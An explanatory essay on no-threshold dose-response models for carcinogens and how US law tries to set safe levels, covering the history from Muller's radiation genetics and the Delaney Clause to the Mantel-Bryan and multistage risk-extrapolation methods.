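# No-threshold dose-response models and the search for a legal safe level for carcinogens

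## Doses, thresholds and what a "safe level" means in law

A carcinogen is a substance, or a form of radiation, that causes cancer. To limit how much of it people may breathe, drink, eat or handle at work, governments need to estimate the effects of small doses. The public is mostly exposed to small doses, but animal experiments and studies of exposed workers mostly show the effects of large ones. Regulators in the United States usually estimate the risk from small doses using the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that added cancer risk is proportional to dose, so that any dose above zero adds some risk. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Identifying and Regulating Carcinogens* (1987), a background paper for Congress, compared the policies of the federal agencies that assess chemical carcinogens and found that all of them used this assumption.

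Several statutes direct the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect health with a margin of safety. Under a no-threshold model, every dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so no level above zero meets that requirement in the ordinary sense of the words. Toxicologists have a working method for finding a safe dose of ordinary poisons, but it relies on a threshold, meaning a dose above zero below which the effect does not occur.

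### The shape of the curve

A dose-response model is a function that gives the probability of an effect at each level of exposure. For chemicals that people swallow, the dose is usually in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg a day). Four shapes come up again and again, with R for the added risk and D for the dose:

- Threshold: R stays at zero up to some dose, then rises.
- Linear: R = aD. Half the dose carries half the risk.
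- Linear-quadratic: R = aD + bD². The curve bends upward at high doses, but at low ones the squared term becomes negligible and what remains is nearly a straight line.
- Hormetic: R first dips below zero, because small doses protect, and rises only later.

These curves can look much alike at high doses but differ at low doses, where data are scarce. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) classify curves by their slope at a dose of zero. A curve that slopes upward there counts as linear, even if it bends sharply at higher doses, so the linear-quadratic curve is "linear". Curves that start out flat count as nonlinear, including threshold curves and the pure quadratic, R = bD², which gives some risk at every dose above zero. A nonlinear curve therefore need not have a threshold, although people often confuse the two ideas.

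EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a background document on toxic effects other than cancer, gives the standard reasoning for why toxicologists expected thresholds. The body compensates and adapts, and a poison must overcome those defences before it causes illness. For example, an organ may have many cells doing the same job, and it can lose a good number of them before its function suffers. For cancer, the agency assumes instead that a small number of molecular events can alter a single cell, which can then multiply without control. If one event in one cell is enough, a smaller dose makes that event rarer but never impossible.

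### The safe-dose method

For effects with a presumed threshold, a laboratory gives groups of animals different daily doses and an assessor looks for the highest dose at which they do no worse than unexposed controls. This is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. The assessor then divides:

safe dose = NOAEL ÷ safety factor

The usual safety factor is 100. The toxicologists Lehman and Fitzhugh defended it in a 1954 article, and EPA concedes that the original choice of such factors looks "rather arbitrary", though later analysis of data lent it some support. The justification changed over the years. Dourson and Stara (1983) recount that different writers gave somewhat different lists of what the factor covered, including the difficulty of estimating people's intake and the chance that chemicals in the diet reinforce one another. The lists mainly reflected concerns that humans may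 be more sensitive than the test animals and that some humans are more sensitive than others, so the later convention was to assign a factor of ten to each concern and multiply the two.

EPA adds another factor of ten when the study was too short to count as long-term, and another when even the lowest dose tested did harm, so that the assessor has to start from an effect level. The factor may be as small as 1 for fluoride's effects on teeth, where good data exist on sensitive people. In a hypothetical example, the agency includes a factor of 0.8 to credit a study with 250 animals in each dose group. Scientists in different EPA programmes, each using their own judgement, sometimes arrived at different safe doses for the same chemical.

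A small study is less likely to detect an effect, so it tends to produce a higher NOAEL and therefore a higher "safe" dose. The EPA came to prefer the terms "reference dose" and "uncertainty factor" to the older "acceptable daily intake" and "safety factor", partly because the older terms wrongly suggested a complete absence of risk. It describes a reference dose as an estimate, accurate to within perhaps a factor of ten, of a daily exposure "likely to be without an appreciable risk" over a lifetime.

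### Slope factors, and one chemical worked both ways

For most carcinogens the EPA instead estimates how much risk each dose adds. Excess lifetime risk is the added probability of cancer over a lifetime because of an exposure, and the slope factor is the excess lifetime risk per unit of dose:

excess lifetime risk = slope factor × dose

UC Davis' *Dose-Response Assessment* defines a lifetime as 70 years. For air, the equivalent of the slope factor is the unit risk, the excess lifetime risk from continuously breathing one microgram per cubic metre. In an example from EPA's *Risk Assessment for Carcinogenic Effects*, the unit risk is 1.5 in a million, so if a million people breathed this concentration all day, every day, for life, the agency would expect no more than 1.5 extra tumours among them. The slope factor and unit risk are both deliberately high estimates. The agency says the true risk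 is probably lower but could be higher, because the estimates depend on assumptions about low doses that nobody can quantify.

To get the slope, an assessor fits a curve to the tumour data and picks a point of departure, a dose near the low end of the observed range. By default, the assessor then draws a straight line from that point to zero dose and zero risk.

A hypothetical chemical causes no observed effect in animals at 1 mg/kg a day and extra tumours in 10% of them at 10 mg/kg a day. The threshold method divides 1 mg/kg a day by 100 to get a safe dose of 0.01 mg/kg a day. The linear method divides 10% by 10 mg/kg a day to get a slope of 0.01 per mg/kg a day, then multiplies that slope by a dose to estimate the added risk. A real assessment would also allow for statistical error and convert animal doses to human ones, which this example omits.

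| Dose (mg/kg a day) | Threshold method | Linear method: excess lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% added tumours, observed | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | no effect observed | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01 | the safe dose | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | a hundredth of the safe dose | 1 in a million |

The dose considered safe under one method carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer under the other. A regulator who wanted a risk of 1 in a million would have to set the limit a hundred times lower. Such gaps mattered in practice. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1987 that many federal limits on carcinogens had been set to prevent other kinds of poisoning, and that agencies had never revised them with cancer in mind.

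The absence of tumours at 1 mg/kg does not show that the straight line is wrong, because the line predicts tumours in only 1% of animals at that dose. Suppose the group had 50 animals and this tumour never arises on its own. Even if the line is exactly right, the chance of seeing no tumours is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60%. For this reason the EPA is wary, in its guidelines, of estimating thresholds from experiments, since there can still be a small risk when a result is not statistically significant.

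The same data also fit a quadratic curve that passes through 10% at 10 mg/kg (R = 0.001 × D²). This curve gives a risk of 1 in 1,000 at 1 mg/kg, which a test on 50 animals would miss about 95% of the time. At 0.01 mg/kg it gives 1 in 10 million, a thousand times less than the straight line. The low-dose estimate depends far more on the choice of curve than on the laboratory measurements, and a good fit to the data does little to help choose between curves.

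### Three kinds of statutory command

Congress has given agencies three broad kinds of instruction about harmful substances, and each calls for different information.

The Delaney Clause of 1958 bans any food additive found to cause cancer, regardless of the dose.

A regulator required by law to weigh risk against cost needs to know how much risk each unit of dose adds, which is the slope of the dose-response curve, and how much it costs to remove that unit. The comparison does not require a threshold. Medicine is the clearest example, since many of the carcinogenic drugs on the market treat cancer, and the Food and Drug Administration accepts some risk of a future tumour in exchange for treating a present one.

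The remaining command is to protect health with a margin of safety. The Clean Air Act requires an "ample margin of safety" for hazardous air pollutants, and according to the EPA document, the Clean Water Act uses the same words. Meeting this command requires a threshold or something that serves the same purpose.

Statutes do not always keep to one type. The EPA reads the federal pesticide law as calling for an ample margin of safety while taking benefits into account. For drinking water, Congress requires the agency to set a health-based level for a contaminant, then an enforceable limit as close to that level as is feasible. Under a no-threshold assumption the only risk-free level is zero, so the enforceable limit depends almost entirely on what is feasible.

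A legal requirement for an ample margin of safety is hard to apply to carcinogens that are assumed to have no threshold. For ordinary poisons, the EPA calculates the margin by dividing the NOAEL by the dose people actually receive. If the NOAEL is 1 mg/kg and people receive 0.01 mg/kg, the margin is 100, and lawyers can argue about whether that is ample. In the linear no-threshold model, harm begins at a dose of zero, so the same calculation gives a margin of zero at any exposure, however small.

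When every dose of a carcinogen is assumed to carry some risk, a regulator who must set a safe level can set the limit at zero, which turns a legal requirement for a margin of safety into a ban. For an air pollutant, that may mean closing the plant that emits it. The regulator can instead treat some risk above zero as safe, which requires judging how much cancer is acceptable.

Regulators can partly avoid this problem by measuring the margin from a dose with a known effect. The European Food Safety Authority has done this since 2005 for carcinogens that damage DNA. It starts from a low-end estimate of the dose that causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals, and generally treats a margin of 10,000 or more as being of low concern. For the example chemical, a margin of 10,000 gives a dose of 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.001 mg/kg a day. Under the straight-line model, the risk at that dose is 1 in 100,000.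 The procedure is workable, but it does not identify a harmless level, and if the straight-line model is right, the regulator has accepted a risk without stating it.

A defender of the margin statutes could reply that "safe" never meant free of all risk, even for ordinary poisons. This seems right. EPA says that nobody can assure the absence of all risk to all people at an acceptable daily intake. Chiu (2020), in slides on probabilistic methods, remarks that most chemical "risk assessments" are actually "safety assessments", and a reference dose has no probability attached. But when a threshold is presumed, an official can reasonably suppose that the remaining risk is close to zero. A slope factor gives a numerical estimate of that risk, and someone has to defend a figure such as 1 in 10,000 once it is in the public record.

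### What "no safe level" can mean

People use the phrase for three different claims.

"No threshold exists" is a biological claim that every dose of a carcinogen, however small, adds some risk. The theory that cancer can start from a single altered cell gives a reason to believe it. Experiments alone can hardly prove it, because a threshold could always lie below the lowest dose tested.

*No threshold has been identified* is a much weaker claim, about the evidence so far. It is true both of a substance with no threshold and of one whose threshold nobody has found. The results from the 50 animals above could not distinguish between these cases.

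"No threshold is assumed" describes what an agency does when it lacks better information. The EPA states in its guidelines that such defaults draw on general scientific knowledge and are also "matters of policy". Without enough evidence about how a substance causes tumours, the agency assumes that risk is linear at low doses, and it would rather overstate a danger than understate it. Strong evidence about a particular substance can displace the default for it. An argument that thresholds are biologically plausible in general does not refute the default, because the agency never needed to claim that thresholds are impossible.

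Both critics and campaigners can confuse the policy of assuming no threshold with the biological claim that no carcinogen has one. A critic who finds a threshold for one chemical has disproved the biological claim, but may think this also refutes the policy. A campaigner may quote the policy as if it were a scientific finding.

EPA treats the effects of ordinary poisons "as if" they had an identifiable threshold, but admits that for most chemicals there is no firm experimental basis for believing in a completely safe dose. The methods for cancer and for other toxic effects therefore differ partly in their default assumptions. Chiu notes that in 2009 the National Research Council recommended a unified approach to both.

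Even a real threshold may be of limited use to a regulator, because each person could have a different one. The threshold for a population is that of its most sensitive member, whom no study is likely to have included.

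## 1927 to 1958: From radiation genetics to the Delaney Clause

The idea that one event in one cell can be enough to cause harm came from research on inherited mutations in fruit flies. Geneticists had used it for almost thirty years before a 1957 paper on leukaemia made it central to the argument about radiation and cancer.

### Muller's flies and the single hit

In 1927 the American geneticist Hermann Muller reported that X-rays cause mutations. Mutations are rare, so he needed an efficient way to count them. He mated irradiated male flies with females he had bred to carry a known lethal gene on one X chromosome, then kept the daughters that inherited this gene along with their father's irradiated X. A male fly gets his only X chromosome from his mother, so half of these daughters' sons died from the known gene. The other half inherited the irradiated X and lived unless it carried a new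 lethal mutation. If a daughter had no sons, Muller counted a new mutation.

*Lewis and the Somatic Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (Lipshitz, 2004) reports that Muller's irradiated flies had almost 200 times the mutation rate of untreated ones. The damage ranged from invisible defects to rearranged chromosomes, and it appeared whether he irradiated sperm or eggs.

Muller claimed in 1930 that the number of mutations was exactly proportional to the dose. Devanney objects in *Ed Lewis' Dilemma*, a critical blog post, that Muller's own data did not support this and that his 1927 and 1928 papers had discussed a nonlinear response. Later experiments gave the claim more support. Caron (2003) recounts in *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, a student thesis sympathetic to Lewis, that Stern and Spencer found a straight-line relationship between dose and mutations in fruit flies down to about 25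 roentgens (r, a unit of X-ray exposure).

The explanation geneticists gave was that a single "hit" by radiation could alter a gene. Suppose that each unit of dose hits a given gene k times on average, and that the hits are independent of one another. The chance of at least one hit at dose D is then

P = 1 − e^(−kD)

which at small doses is almost exactly kD, a straight line through zero. If a mutation needed two hits, the chance at small doses would be about (kD)²/2. At a dose where kD is 0.02, the one-hit chance is about 2% and the two-hit chance about 0.02%. Halving the dose halves the first figure and quarters the second.

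If cells never repair a hit, hits add up over a lifetime. A dose spread over thirty years would then do as much genetic damage as the same dose delivered in a minute.

### From a tolerance dose to no threshold

People who worked with X-rays had at first assumed that some dose was safe. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller looked for a dose that X-ray operators seemed to tolerate without injury, and proposed a limit of one-hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin, spread over a month. This "tolerance dose" resembled the method later used to set safe doses for poisons. After the Second World War, American standard-setters changed the term to "permissible dose", partly because geneticists doubted that any dose was harmless to genes.

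In the mid-1950s, many scientists and officials in the United States and Britain still argued that radiation below a certain dose would not cause cancer, according to *Edward B. Lewis*, a memoir of the geneticist (Lipshitz, 2014).

By then the question was political, because hydrogen bomb tests were scattering radioactive fallout around the world. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the weapons programme and was also responsible for protecting the public from its radiation. It treated 3.9 r a year as safe for people living near the Nevada test site. In 1954 its chairman said that radiation from the tests was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way".

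The Caltech geneticist Alfred Sturtevant answered him that year in a public address, which Caron summarises. Sturtevant said that mutations rise in direct proportion to dose, that there is almost certainly no threshold, that successive exposures add up, and that the great majority of mutations are harmful. He did not call for an end to the tests. He thought the gains might be worth the risk, but that the government had to admit the risk existed.

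The National Academy of Sciences then took up the subject in its Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation (BEAR) study. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for it, and six committees produced reports between 1956 and 1963, according to National Academies Press. Muller and Sturtevant both sat on the genetics panel, which reported in June 1956. It concluded that even very small amounts of radiation could damage hereditary material, and that the harm to later generations was roughly proportional to the total mutation rate. In *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, Calabrese and Giordano (2022), severe critics of the panel, regard its report as the most significant document in the history of cancer risk assessment.

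In radiation protection, the no-threshold view came with a limit above zero from the start. The panel wrote that nobody could eliminate all the risk, and that society had to weigh genetic damage against the benefits of medicine, nuclear power and defence, a judgement in which science could give only limited help. It proposed that the average person's reproductive organs should receive no more than 10 r above natural background until the age of 30.

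### Lewis carries the line over to cancer

The 1956 reports contained very little about cancer. Edward B. Lewis, another Caltech fruit-fly geneticist, had begun looking at leukaemia the year before. In a November 1955 memo, he wrote that leukaemia was unlikely to follow the same straight-line relationship with dose as inherited mutations. He had changed his mind by May 1957, when *Science* published his paper "Leukemia and Ionizing Radiation".

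Lewis used existing records on four groups of people:

- survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki
- adults whose doctors had treated them with radiation for ankylosing spondylitis, an arthritis of the spine
- infants who had received radiation for an enlarged thymus gland
- American radiologists, exposed at work over many years

Lewis estimated that there were about 2 extra cases of leukaemia per million people per year for each rad received (a unit of absorbed dose, roughly equal to 1 r here). The risk per rad was similar in groups with very different doses, as expected if risk rises in a straight line with dose. Lewis called this "presumptive evidence" that the relationship was linear or nearly so, and said he found no evidence of a threshold in the data.

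Lewis then offered a possible explanation for why leukaemia would rise in proportion to dose. Muller had suggested in 1937 that radiation causes cancer by mutating somatic cells, which are the cells of the body other than sperm and eggs. If a somatic mutation can start a leukaemia, and mutations rise in proportion to dose, leukaemia should too. Lewis did not claim that this explanation covered all cancers, but it allowed decades of fly data to support a claim about people at doses for which there were hardly any human data.

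The chemist Linus Pauling, a leading opponent of bomb tests, immediately multiplied the estimate by the world's population and calculated that each year of testing would cause 8,000 leukaemia deaths. Lewis thought this figure was too high because most of the fallout stayed in the northern hemisphere.

The paper had weaknesses. A. W. Kimball, a statistician at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, complained that Lewis had applied one curve of dose against distance to both Japanese cities, although the bombs and the terrain were different. Kimball also found that Lewis's 95% confidence limits were actually 90% limits, an error Lewis had copied from a mislabelled table. Austin Brues of the AEC's Argonne laboratory questioned the doses of the survivors furthest from the explosions who later developed leukaemia. Lewis had estimated the average dose at that distance at about 50 rem, roughly 50 rad.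 But these people had suffered acute radiation sickness, so Brues concluded that they must have received at least 100 rad, which removed much of the low-dose evidence. He added that the dose-response line should not be straight if several events are needed to start a leukaemia, as he thought likely.

Sutow and Conard note that the British spondylitis patients had received therapeutic doses, so their records gave no evidence about doses below 500 rad. The straight line in the Japanese data ran from 100 to 900 rad. Lewis estimated the radiologists' exposure at perhaps 0.1 rad a day or less, but at 0.1 rad a working day, a thirty-year career adds up to about 750 rad. Their leukaemias were therefore evidence about slow exposure, but gave Lewis little evidence about small total doses.

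Caron reports that Lewis believed the AEC had prompted both critics. That may be true, but it does not answer their criticisms. Kimball did not argue for a threshold, and he wrote that anyone who used the same data to establish one would be open to similar criticism. George Beadle, who headed Lewis's division at Caltech, also said that the human data fitted either hypothesis.

This seems the right reading of the evidence available in 1957. Lewis had shown that radiation causes leukaemia in people and had made a reasonable estimate of the slope at high doses. The line from those doses down to zero rested on the analogy with mutation. At the congressional hearings that summer, Lewis also argued that if nobody can know the risk to large numbers of people, it is prudent to assume the worse case.

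### Russell's mice and the rate of exposure

In December 1958 William Russell and colleagues at Oak Ridge published a result that contradicted part of the genetic theory. They irradiated normal mice and mated them with a stock that carried two copies of each of seven recessive genes, most of them affecting coat colour. A new mutation in any of the seven showed up as a visible change in the offspring.

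Russell exposed some mice to radiation at about 90 r a minute and others at about 90 r a week. For the same total dose, slow exposure produced between a quarter and a third as many mutations in the cells that produce sperm. Slow exposure also did less damage to immature eggs. According to Calabrese and Giordano, Russell had firmly believed that cells could not repair mutations caused by radiation until his own experiment changed his mind. Muller later confirmed the effect in fruit flies.

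The experiment showed that the effect of radiation depended on how quickly the dose was received as well as on the total. A risk estimate based on bomb survivors, who received their dose in an instant, might therefore be several times too high for people exposed slowly. The result also weakened Lewis's argument, which relied partly on mutations adding up in the same way however long the exposure took.

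Russell's experiment did not show a threshold. If repair removes 70% of hits when radiation arrives slowly, the risk at dose D falls from kD to 0.3kD, which is a flatter line but still passes straight through zero. A threshold would require repair to remove every hit below some dose. Most of Russell's mice had received hundreds of roentgens in total, so the experiment did not test small doses. Russell and his colleagues cautioned that the lower mutation rates were still appreciable.

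### The Calabrese dispute

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, supports hormesis, the view that small doses can be beneficial. He has argued for more than a decade that the no-threshold model began in scientific misconduct. In *Linear Non-Threshold (LNT) historical discovery milestones* (2022), he calls the foundations of cancer risk assessment "flawed and corrupt".

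His criticism began with Muller. Physics Today's *Attack on radiation geneticists triggers furor* (2011) reported his allegation that Muller and his collaborator Curt Stern had played down evidence that low doses might be harmless, and that Muller's Nobel speech had been misleading. The evidence came from Ernst Caspari's experiment on 50,000 flies. Caspari found no extra mutations below a certain dose and dose rate, according to Atomic Insights' *Muller influenced the BEAR to adopt the Linear No Threshold (LNT) assumption*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog. Muller received the paper about five weeks before his lecture in December 1946. He asked for the experiment to be repeated, then told his Nobel audience that there was no threshold dose. The request was reasonable, even by the blog's account. If that account is right, Muller was more confident in the lecture than he should have been, because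 he knew of a contrary result that nobody had yet explained.

Calabrese then turned to the 1956 panel. According to UMass Amherst, he claims that its leaders deliberately left out a study by James Neel and William Schull, which found no genetic damage in the children of bomb survivors. In a 2016 rebuttal, Calabrese accused the panel of misrepresenting the research record "in order to enhance an ideological agenda". He also points to a financial incentive, since in February 1956 the panel's chairman, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, told members that he would seek substantial funds for genetics if they came up with a good case for it.

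Jan Beyea, Calabrese's most persistent critic, replied in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*. Beyea found that the studies available in 1956 overwhelmingly favoured a linear genetic response and that the panel had suppressed no calculations. Studies that departed from the linear prediction more often pointed to a higher risk at low doses than to a lower one. In Beyea's view, Calabrese had neglected statistics and misread some of the texts on which he based his accusations of bias. Statistics also matter in interpreting the Neel and Schull study, because a failure to detect damage in survivors' children does not establish a threshold.

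Newly found letters gave Calabrese better evidence for a narrower charge. In 1960 four panel members, including Muller, Sturtevant and Russell, wrote that the panel had not approved the 1956 "Report to the Public" before its release. Staff from *Scientific American* had written it, and Weaver, a mathematician, had accepted it under time pressure. Calabrese and Giordano conclude that the Academy deceived the public and should retract the report.

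The Academy seems to have passed off an unapproved text as the panel's work, but the quoted passages do not show members objecting to linearity. Muller objected to a sentence that called human gene mutations "universally" harmful. The panel also published a separate technical report in *Science*, and Sturtevant had publicly defended the no-threshold view two years earlier.

A larger group of radiation scientists denies that the history matters much for current policy. Little, Ainsbury and colleagues, in *Response to Calabrese and Selby*, write that the model rests mainly on studies of exposed people, and on prudence. They trace its use in radiation protection to the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose 1965 recommendations said nobody knew whether a threshold existed. The Commission conceded that the no-threshold assumption might be wrong, but adopted it because it was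 unlikely to underestimate the risk. Beyea (2016), in *The linear no-threshold theory*, adds that fruit-fly data lost their importance once Russell's mouse data became available in the 1960s, and that large human studies have since become the main evidence.

This argument counters the claim that the no-threshold model is invalid if the 1956 panel behaved badly. But it is incomplete as history, because Lewis used fly genetics to justify extending the dose-response line for cancer down to zero dose.

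### The Delaney Clause

Congress acted on carcinogens in food in September 1958, three months before Russell's paper appeared, by passing the Food Additives Amendment. Until then, the government had to show that a chemical in food was harmful before it could act. The amendment required manufacturers to show that an additive was safe before selling it. James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led a House inquiry into chemicals in food, insisted on a further rule for cancer. Under the clause named after him, the government may not treat an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it, or if other appropriate tests show that it is a carcinogen.

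The Delaney Clause does not mention dose, potency, benefits or cost. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still has to judge whether a test is appropriate and whether it shows that an additive causes cancer. If the agency finds that it does, it cannot set a tolerance for the additive.

Supporters of the ban argued that nobody could say what dose of a carcinogen would be safe. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute was a prominent scientist who held this view, and an international cancer symposium in Rome had taken a similar position on food additives in 1956. The FDA's parent department thought the clause unnecessary, since the agency would refuse to approve a carcinogen under the general safety rule anyway. Two years later, when Congress was extending the ban to colour additives, the department's head, Arthur Flemming, defended the ban. He testified that he had no basis for asking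 Congress for discretion to set safe tolerances, because no one could tell him how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen.

This argument requires only that nobody had identified a threshold, not that none exists or that Lewis's linear dose-response relationship is correct.

A flat ban made sense in those circumstances. Regulators had no accepted method of calculating the risk from a small dose, so any tolerance they set would have been a guess, and the people who ate the food would have borne the risk of a bad one. The ban also seemed inexpensive, because few additives were known carcinogens and manufacturers could often replace or omit a preservative or dye at little cost.

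The ban did not cover carcinogens that occur naturally in food. The legal definition of "food additive" also excluded substances that the government had approved before 1958 and those that experts generally recognised as safe. The clause treated all the carcinogens it did cover alike, whether weak or strong.

The reach of the Delaney Clause also depended on what chemists could measure. The definition of an additive includes substances that can be expected to migrate into food, for example from packaging. In the 1950s laboratories typically worked in parts per million, and a chemical present at one part per billion went unnoticed. Over the following decades detection limits fell to parts per billion and then, for some substances, to parts per trillion. Even at one part per trillion, a gram of food contains about 3 billion molecules of a typical small chemical. With a more sensitive instrument,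 an analyst can therefore find a carcinogen in unchanged food that earlier tests had reported as free of it. On the linear model, one part per trillion carries a millionth of the risk of one part per million, but the clause applies equally to both.

In 1962, four years after passing the Delaney Clause, Congress allowed farmers to give carcinogenic drugs to livestock if government-approved tests found no residue in the meat. "No residue" meant less than the approved test could detect, so the permitted amount fell whenever the government approved a more sensitive test.

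## 1954 to 1980: Estimating risk at doses too low to test

Congress banned carcinogenic food additives in 1958 partly because nobody had an accepted way to calculate the risk from a small dose. Over the next two decades, statisticians produced several formulas for doing so. These could fit the same animal test results about equally well, yet give risk estimates that differed a thousandfold or more at the doses people receive.

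### What a test with no tumours can rule out

Suppose a laboratory gives a chemical to n animals and none develops a tumour, and that this tumour never arises on its own. If the true risk at that dose is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the value of p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for small risks p is approximately 3/n. Finding no tumours in 50 animals therefore rules out only risks above about 6%. Ruling out a risk of 1 in a million would require about three million animals, all free of tumours.

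Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, did the same calculation with stricter requirements. Nathan Mantel was a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, and Ray Bryan worked on viruses there. They calculated that they would need some 460 million tumour-free mice to be 99% sure that a risk was below 1 in 100 million. They also doubted that very large studies would help, because a few of the mice would almost certainly develop unusual diseases by chance, and nobody could then rule out the chemical as the cause.

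This assumes no background tumours. If 10% of untreated animals develop the same tumour, the laboratory has to compare a treated group with a control group, and chance affects the count in both. Even if both groups had the same observed tumour rate, each would need roughly 500 billion animals to bring the 95% limit on the difference down to 1 in a million.

Ordinary tests were far less sensitive than this. The pathologist R. L. Carter estimated that a standard test would normally detect an increase in risk of 3% or more, according to *Carcinogenicity Testing* (Fox, 1978), a review of the proceedings of a London symposium. Carter added that no animal test was suitable for weak carcinogens.

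Laboratories make up for small groups of animals by using large doses. The Office of Technology Assessment found that federal guidelines agreed on setting the top dose as high as possible without shortening the animals' lives through toxic effects other than cancer. This makes a carcinogen easier to detect, but it widens the gap between the doses tested and the doses people receive. Radiation research had a similar gap. Wright and Peto (1969), in *An elementary theory leading to non-linear dose-risk relationships for radiation carcinogenesis*, pointed out that radiation protection dealt with doses of about 1 rad a year, while the cancer data came from people who had received about 100 rads or more. There was no established theory for estimating the risk at the lower doses from data at the higher ones.

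Mantel and Bryan thought that insisting on absolute safety could make people less safe. No experiment can prove absolute safety, so officials end up accepting the absence of tumors in 100 animals as proof. At 99% assurance, that result rules out only risks above 4.5%.

### From one hit to several stages

The simplest way to extrapolate was to use the one-hit formula from genetics, with cancer in place of mutation: P(d) = 1 − e^(−λd). One measurement is enough to estimate λ, the expected number of hits per unit of dose. At low doses, the curve is almost a straight line.

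One-hit theory does not easily explain why cancer is mainly a disease of old age. If a single event is enough to cause cancer and exposure is constant, that event is equally likely every year. In 1954, Peter Armitage and Richard Doll proposed instead that a cell must go through several changes in a fixed order before it becomes malignant.

Suppose a cell becomes cancerous after k changes, each of which happens at a small constant rate. The chance that a given change has happened by age t is roughly proportional to t. For a cancer to start this year, k − 1 changes must already have happened and the last must happen this year, so the rate of new cancers rises as t^(k − 1). With six changes, a 60-year-old's rate is 2⁵, or 32, times that of a 30-year-old.

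Dose enters the theory by speeding up some of the changes. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976), in *Fundamental carcinogenic processes*, write the rate of each change as a + bd, where a is the rate without the chemical and b is the effect of each unit of dose. The cancer rate is proportional to the product of these terms. For two stages it is

(a₁ + b₁d)(a₂ + b₂d) = a₁a₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)d + b₁b₂d²

The first term is the background rate of cancer. At low doses the squared term becomes negligible and the linear middle term remains. If neither change ever happened without the chemical, a₁ and a₂ would both be zero, so the middle term would disappear and the risk would rise with the square of the dose. A cancer that needs two changes can therefore have a linear response at low doses, provided that at least one of them also happens without the chemical.

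### Mantel and Bryan's "virtual safety"

Mantel and Bryan proposed that regulators stop asking for absolute safety and pick a risk small enough to count as "virtual safety". They suggested 1 in 100 million, which they described as arbitrary. The dose that meets such a target became known as the virtually safe dose. Their proposal did not rely on any theory of how cancer starts.

To find it they used a probit curve, a standard tool for testing drugs and poisons. It assumes that each animal has its own tolerance, and that tolerances follow a bell curve when plotted against the logarithm of the dose:

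P(d) = Φ(a + b log₁₀ d)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre. The slope b is the number of standard deviations the curve moves for each tenfold change in dose. Risk drops faster with a steeper slope as the dose falls, so assuming too steep a slope makes a low dose look safer than it is.

Mantel and Bryan reported slopes of 10 to 50 or more for ordinary poisons, about 3 for antibiotics and about 2 in work with viruses. They chose a slope of 1 to be cautious. They noted that inbred laboratory animals tend to give steep curves because they resemble one another, while a mixed human population may give a shallow one. Even if the true curve was not a probit curve, their method was cautious as long as the average slope between the tested dose and the safe dose was at least 1.

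Their worked example starts with no tumours in 100 mice. The 99% upper limit on the risk is 4.5%, which corresponds to a point 1.695 standard deviations below the centre of the bell curve. A risk of 1 in 100 million corresponds to a point 5.612 standard deviations below. The difference is 3.917, so at a slope of 1 the dose has to fall by a factor of 10^3.917, or about 8,300. The table compares their results with those from a straight line drawn from the same upper limit to zero.

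| Mice tested, none with tumours | Highest risk not excluded (99% assurance) | Safe dose as a fraction of the tested dose, probit | Same, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8% | 1/18,000 | 1/8,800,000 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 1/8,300 | 1/4,500,000 |
| 500 | 0.92% | 1/1,800 | 1/920,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 1/1,000 | 1/460,000 |

A manufacturer who tested 1,000 mice instead of 100 could get a limit about eight times higher. Mantel cared about this incentive to test more animals. In *Estimating 'safe' levels, a hazardous undertaking*, Mantel and Schneiderman (1975) complained that regulators applied a double standard by acting much more strictly when the evidence was clearer, which might discourage companies from testing carefully.

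For a potent carcinogen, the method still gave a very low limit. Mantel and Bryan applied it to an older experiment in which mice received a single injection of methylcholanthrene at one of 12 doses. The four lowest doses caused no tumours. The calculated safe dose was 0.00000009 mg per mouse, about a ten-thousandth of a dose that had caused no tumours in 41 mice. They accepted that this was, in practice, zero.

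Mantel, Bohidar and colleagues (1975), in *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens*, found better ways to allow for background tumours and to combine results from several doses and experiments. None of these methods could establish the slope of the dose-response curve below the tested doses. Weil (1972), a toxicologist, addressed the same problem in *Statistics vs Safety Factors and Scientific Judgment in the Evaluation of Safety* and stressed that many factors affect the curve's slope and shape.

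### Similar fits, different risks

Mantel and Bryan's paper also contains a comparison that shows how much depends on the choice of curve. They started from a dose with a risk of 1% and calculated how far it had to fall to bring the risk down to 1 in 100 million:

- On a two-hit curve, to one-thousandth.
- On a probit curve with a slope of 1, to about one two-thousandth.
- On a one-hit curve, to about one-millionth.

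If a regulator set the limit with the two-hit curve and the one-hit curve was correct, the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the target.

Laboratory data are a poor guide to which curve is right. Mantel and Bryan noted that in the middle of its range, a one-hit curve looks much like a probit curve with a slope of 2. Here are the two curves, both drawn through a dose that gives half the animals tumours:

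| Dose, relative to the one giving 50% tumours | One-hit | Probit, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 29% | 27% |
| 1/100 | 7 in 1,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 7 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |

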